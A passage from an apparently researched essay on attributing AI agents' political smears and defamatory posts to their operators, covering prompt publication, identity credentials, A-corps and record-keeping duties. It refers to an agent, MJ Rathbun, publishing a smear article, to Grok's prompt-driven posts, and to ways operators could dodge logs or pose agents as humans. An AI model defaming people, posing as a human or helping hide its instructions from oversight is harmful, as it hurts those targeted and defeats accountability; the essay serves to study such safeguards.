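xAI's published prompts have already shown both the value and the limits of this. The public file let outsiders measure how edits changed Grok's politics, but the retired instructions seem to have reached Grok from elsewhere in the code. An effective rule would have to cover every standing instruction the model receives, whatever file it comes from, and give the date of each change. Dates matter because they let outsiders run the model before and after an edit. That comparison needs no agreed definition of accuracy, so it avoids the argument about neutrality. Retraining would remain invisible unless companies also had to announce it.

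Shambaugh might have been warier if he had read MJ Rathbun's personality file in advance, but he would not have learned from it who ran the agent or what its operator had said that night.

Campaigns would probably respond by changing what they write. In the model of the driver and the police officer, hints become vaguer as the danger of proof grows, and publication makes explicit instructions very dangerous. In the invented figures for the four kinds of instruction, 300 of every 1,000 campaigns that wanted a smear either dictated it or wrote a rule against the charity. If publication led all of them to write "win the arguments" instead, 700 in 1,000 guilty campaigns would give that instruction, compared with 200 in 1,000 innocent ones. The probability that a campaign giving it wanted a smear would rise from 33 to 47 per cent. Publication would have caught nobody, and every campaign that wrote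 those words, including the honest ones, would look more suspicious.

The rule would still do some good, because a vague prompt less reliably produces a particular lie. In the die-roll experiments, though, vagueness made people more willing to ask for cheating. If a publication requirement leads campaigns to write vaguer prompts, some staff who would have been reluctant to spell out a smear may find it easier to ask for one. Publication would also reveal honest strategy to rivals, such as which voters a campaign hopes to persuade. This is an argument for storing prompts instead of publishing them, so that a court or regulator could see them but rivals could not.

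Companies could also disclose an agent's error rate. If a developer had to report how often its model falsely accuses people of crimes, a campaign that bought the model could hardly call such an accusation unforeseeable. The three groups think standard tests could be included in "model cards", which work somewhat like nutrition labels, but that current tests are too unreliable for the law to require.

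### Sponsor lines and anonymous speech

Federal law has long required political advertisements to name whoever paid for them and, if an independent group paid, to state that no candidate authorised them. That rule already applied in 1988, so the sponsor line on an advertisement like the Horton one named the group and also served as the Bush campaign's denial. It did not help establish whether the group and the campaign had coordinated.

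The FEC's rule would not cover most of what the campaign's agent does, because it requires a sponsor line on online material only when someone pays to place it on another person's site or app, and replying under a rival's post is free. Payment used to be a rough guide to scale, because only someone with money could reach thousands of voters. An agent can write five hundred replies in a weekend for very little money, so a rule based on volume or automation would cover those replies better than one based on payment.

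Any wider rule has to respect anonymous speech. In 1988 Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets against a school tax in Ohio, some signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers". The state fined her $100 because those leaflets did not carry her name. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down the law as applied to her, holding that people may have good reasons to hide their names, including fear of retaliation. The Court did not rule out narrower requirements, and in *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), eight of the nine justices upheld sponsor-line and disclosure requirements for election advertising.

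Congress could therefore probably require a registered campaign to put its name on its agents' posts. It could less easily require the same of a private citizen who uses an agent to oppose a school tax. But McIntyre was one woman handing out leaflets, and a citizen with a few hundred agents could appear to be many people. Courts have not settled whether the right to speak anonymously protects that.

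Recording a name is also different from publishing it. In *Buckley v. American Constitutional Law Foundation* (1999), the Supreme Court struck down a Colorado rule that people collecting signatures for a petition must wear name badges. The Court noted that an affidavit collectors also had to file with the state, unlike the badges, did not expose them to harassment while they talked to voters. A sealed record of who runs an agent resembles the affidavit. Courts could open it under a test like the one in *Doe v. Cahill* for unmasking anonymous critics.

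### A signed chain from person to agent

In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) propose a way to record that link. The record would let a website verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that the person has authorized what it is trying to do. The proposal builds on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards behind many "sign in with" buttons.

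The chain depends on digital signatures. The signer uses a secret key that only they hold, and anyone can check the result with a matching public key. If somebody changes a single character of the signed text, the check fails. Applied to the campaign, the chain would work roughly as follows:

1. An identity provider, such as an email company or an employer, signs a credential confirming who a staff member is.
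2. The agent receives a credential with its own identifier and facts about it, such as what it can and cannot do.
3. The staff member signs a third credential that links the first two and lists what the agent may do, for instance reply to posts but not send private messages.
4. The agent presents these to the social network, which checks the signatures before letting it post.

South and colleagues note that this can be much like letting a calendar app read someone's appointments, so a small operator could probably manage it. But weak proof of identity weakens the rest of the scheme. The scheme accepts an email account as proof, and somebody who wants to hide can open one under a false name.

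Running a model on one's own computer would not by itself defeat the scheme, because the website does the checking. An operator could evade it more easily by having the agent log in as a human. Even if GitHub had demanded credentials from declared agents, MJ Rathbun's operator could have stopped declaring that MJ Rathbun was an agent.

If GitHub had successfully demanded these credentials, it would have known on the day of the attack who the operator was, and Shambaugh could have asked a court for the name. The operator might also have supervised the agent more closely, knowing they could be found. But the credential would have recorded only the agent's permission to post, not what the operator told it afterwards, so Shambaugh's 75 per cent estimate would not have changed.

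The chain would do little about Grok's posts, since everyone knows xAI runs the account, but the same technique could help inside the company. If Grok loaded a prompt change only after its author and a reviewer had signed it, one employee could not have made the May 2025 change alone, and xAI would have known who made it. This use is an inference from the proposal, which concerns agents that deal with outside services.

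An official campaign account is equally easy to trace. The chain matters more if the agent posts from an account with no visible connection to the campaign, but it may stop short of the campaign itself. If a consultancy runs the agent, the credential names one of the consultancy's employees. The campaign can then say that independent supporters did it, as the Bush campaign said about the Horton ad. To prevent this, a rule would have to extend the chain to whoever pays for or directs the agent.

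### Proof of a person without a name

A platform could try to catch agents posing as humans by asking every user for identification, but users would lose much of their privacy. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) suggests a more private option. A trusted issuer, such as a state that already gives people tax numbers, would give each person at most one credential. The holder could use it to prove to a website that they are a real person without revealing which one. Each website would see a different pseudonym, and the issuer and the websites could not connect a person's accounts even if they pooled their records.

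This protects somebody like McIntyre well. It also limits a campaign that wants to attack the charity through two hundred invented neighbours, because the campaign would need two hundred real people to lend their credentials. But the system is designed so that it cannot reveal who is behind a post. MJ Rathbun's operator could have attached a valid credential to the agent's account and stayed anonymous.

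With the credential, GitHub could have banned the person behind the account and recognised them if they came back under a new name, without knowing who they were. The ban would require no finding about intent, so GitHub could impose it even if nobody could tell whether the operator had ordered an attack. It would not compensate the victim or remove the article from other sites.

Adler and colleagues warn that, without something like this, institutions may link people's legal identities to complete records of what they do online. Authenticated delegation could move in that direction if every website demanded a legal name. But a platform could combine the two ideas by letting ordinary users prove only that they are people, and requiring a traceable owner for accounts that post automatically. People could still speak anonymously by writing their own posts.

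### Companies run by AI

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) make a more radical proposal in *How to Count AIs*. They describe a household in 2030 whose AI agent improves the internet connection by launching seventeen copies of itself and consulting other companies' agents. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the household has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can identify the one that authorised the connection.

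Arbel and colleagues use "thin" identity to mean linking each of an AI's actions to a human, much as banks must identify their customers. "Thick" identity means distinguishing one AI agent from another, so that the law can penalise the right one. They propose to achieve both with "A-corps", companies that humans own and AI systems run. An A-corp could hold property, make contracts and be sued. Each of its actions would need a secure digital certificate, and the law would require its owners to be identifiable people. Its AI managers would have a reason to prevent wrongdoing, since damages would use up money the company needs for its goals.

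The certificate would have led Shambaugh to an owner if the operator had used it. Operators have a strong incentive to use it for contracts, because without it the company has legally done nothing. But a smear damages the rival with or without a certificate, so an agent that makes deals as an A-corp could still post insults without identifying itself as one. Arbel and colleagues expect voluntary adoption to be insufficient and discuss legal mandates.

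An A-corp might also give a principal a new excuse. Under the proposal, owners could be responsible where they "could reasonably have averted AI harm". A campaign that owned an A-corp could reply that it set up a lawful company, whose managers made their own decision about the charity. The A-corp could then actually be the "separate legal entity" that Rivers read into Air Canada's defence. The rival would at least have a defendant with assets, provided the law required A-corps to hold enough money or insurance to pay for the harm they might do. For hobbyists like MJ Rathbun's operator, the paperwork and capital needed for a company would be a much heavier burden than a login credential.

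### Keeping the instructions and the logs

Ferguson has praised audit trails but not required them, whereas the EU's AI Act requires them for some AI systems. It classes a system as high-risk if it is intended to influence how people vote and voters deal with it directly. Such systems must record events automatically, and the organisations that use them must keep any logs they control for at least six months. These requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

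American courts can already punish some destruction of records. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a party must take reasonable steps to preserve electronic records once it expects a lawsuit. A court may presume that lost records were damaging only if the party meant to deprive its opponent of them. The rival would have to prove that the campaign deleted the logs with that intent before the presumption could help show that the campaign intended the smear. If the campaign never recorded anything, the rule does not apply.

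The European Commission proposed a stronger rule in its AI Liability Directive of 2022, which would have let courts order companies to disclose or preserve evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a company disobeyed, the court would have presumed that it had broken its duty of care unless it proved otherwise. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to software and other products sold after 9 December 2026, a court can similarly presume that a product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence. But that directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, not harm to reputation.

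Applying the idea to agents that speak in public is an inference from these laws. Under such a rule, anyone whose agent posts without approval would have to keep its instructions, the date and content of every change to them, the operator's messages and whatever the agent read before posting. A court could order them to hand over the records relevant to a disputed post. If they had kept nothing, the court would presume they had authorised the post unless they proved otherwise.

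The presumption would also make missing records more informative. Suppose that, without a duty to keep logs, 60 per cent of campaigns that wanted a smear have none, as do 50 per cent of other campaigns. Missing logs then raise the probability that a campaign wanted the smear only from 20 to 23 per cent. Now suppose that, with a duty, only 3 per cent of honest campaigns have no logs, compared with 30 per cent of those that wanted a smear. Missing logs would then raise the probability from 20 to 71 per cent. These figures are invented, but the direction is plausible because logs protect honest campaigns and expose dishonest ones.

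In the United States, a public figure suing for defamation must prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence, so a law that presumed malice from missing logs would probably be unconstitutional. A presumption that the campaign had authorised the post would therefore help the charity, a private plaintiff, more than the rival, who would still have to prove actual malice.

If the agent reads 20,000 characters before each of its five hundred replies, the whole weekend's record takes up about 10 megabytes, which weakens the objection that keeping it would cost too much. Small operators would have more trouble knowing what the law requires than paying for storage, so software like OpenClaw would have to keep the record by default. Lawmakers could also exempt agents that post only a few messages a day, though a single post can still do harm, as MJ Rathbun's article did.

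Privacy is a more serious concern. The logs of an agent that texts voters contain the voters' replies, which may mention their health or immigration status. A six-month limit and a court's control over disclosure would reduce the risk, but a campaign could still misuse the records or hackers could steal them. The law could let campaigns encrypt voters' replies so that only a court-appointed expert can read them.

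An operator could also edit the logs. To guard against this, the software could send an independent body a cryptographic hash of each day's record, a short code calculated from the text. The hash doesn't reveal the contents, but if anyone later changed the record, its hash would no longer match. MJ Rathbun's operator could then have proved that the published personality file was the one in use on the night of the attack. The hash cannot prove that a record was complete when the software made it.

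Someone who hosts their own model can exploit that gap by giving the agent an unlogged instruction, or by writing the smear elsewhere and pasting it in. If the model is open-weight, investigators could check by giving the same model the logged input and calculating how likely it was to produce the disputed post, since a language model assigns a probability to each possible next word. If the log contained only "win the arguments" and some posts about school buses, and the model was extremely unlikely to bring up the charity's donations, something was probably missing from the log. The test would be less conclusive if the thread already mentioned the charity, and it would fail if the operator had secretly retrained the model or destroyed it.

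For Grok, a duty to keep records would mostly preserve what xAI probably has already, such as logins and code history. It would be harder to find someone entitled to demand them. Campact could complain of a false statement about itself, but the user who asked about a pitcher's pay and got a reply about South Africa had no obvious claim. A regulator with the power to inspect the records could have found out within days who changed the prompt in May and whether anyone had asked for the change. For MJ Rathbun, the records would have been useful only if its owner could be traced, because a court cannot order an unknown person to produce them.

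The duty would make the most difference to the campaign, because the campaign is easy to identify and would have the evidence in its own files. If its staff had read a smear in a trial run and left the prompt alone, the log would show it. Staff who knew about the duty might telephone the real instruction to a consultant, who would then type a bland version for the agent. But the record would still contain the agent's reports to the consultant and the consultant's response to the first complaint. To keep its role hidden, the campaign would need a human go-between willing to keep quiet under oath.
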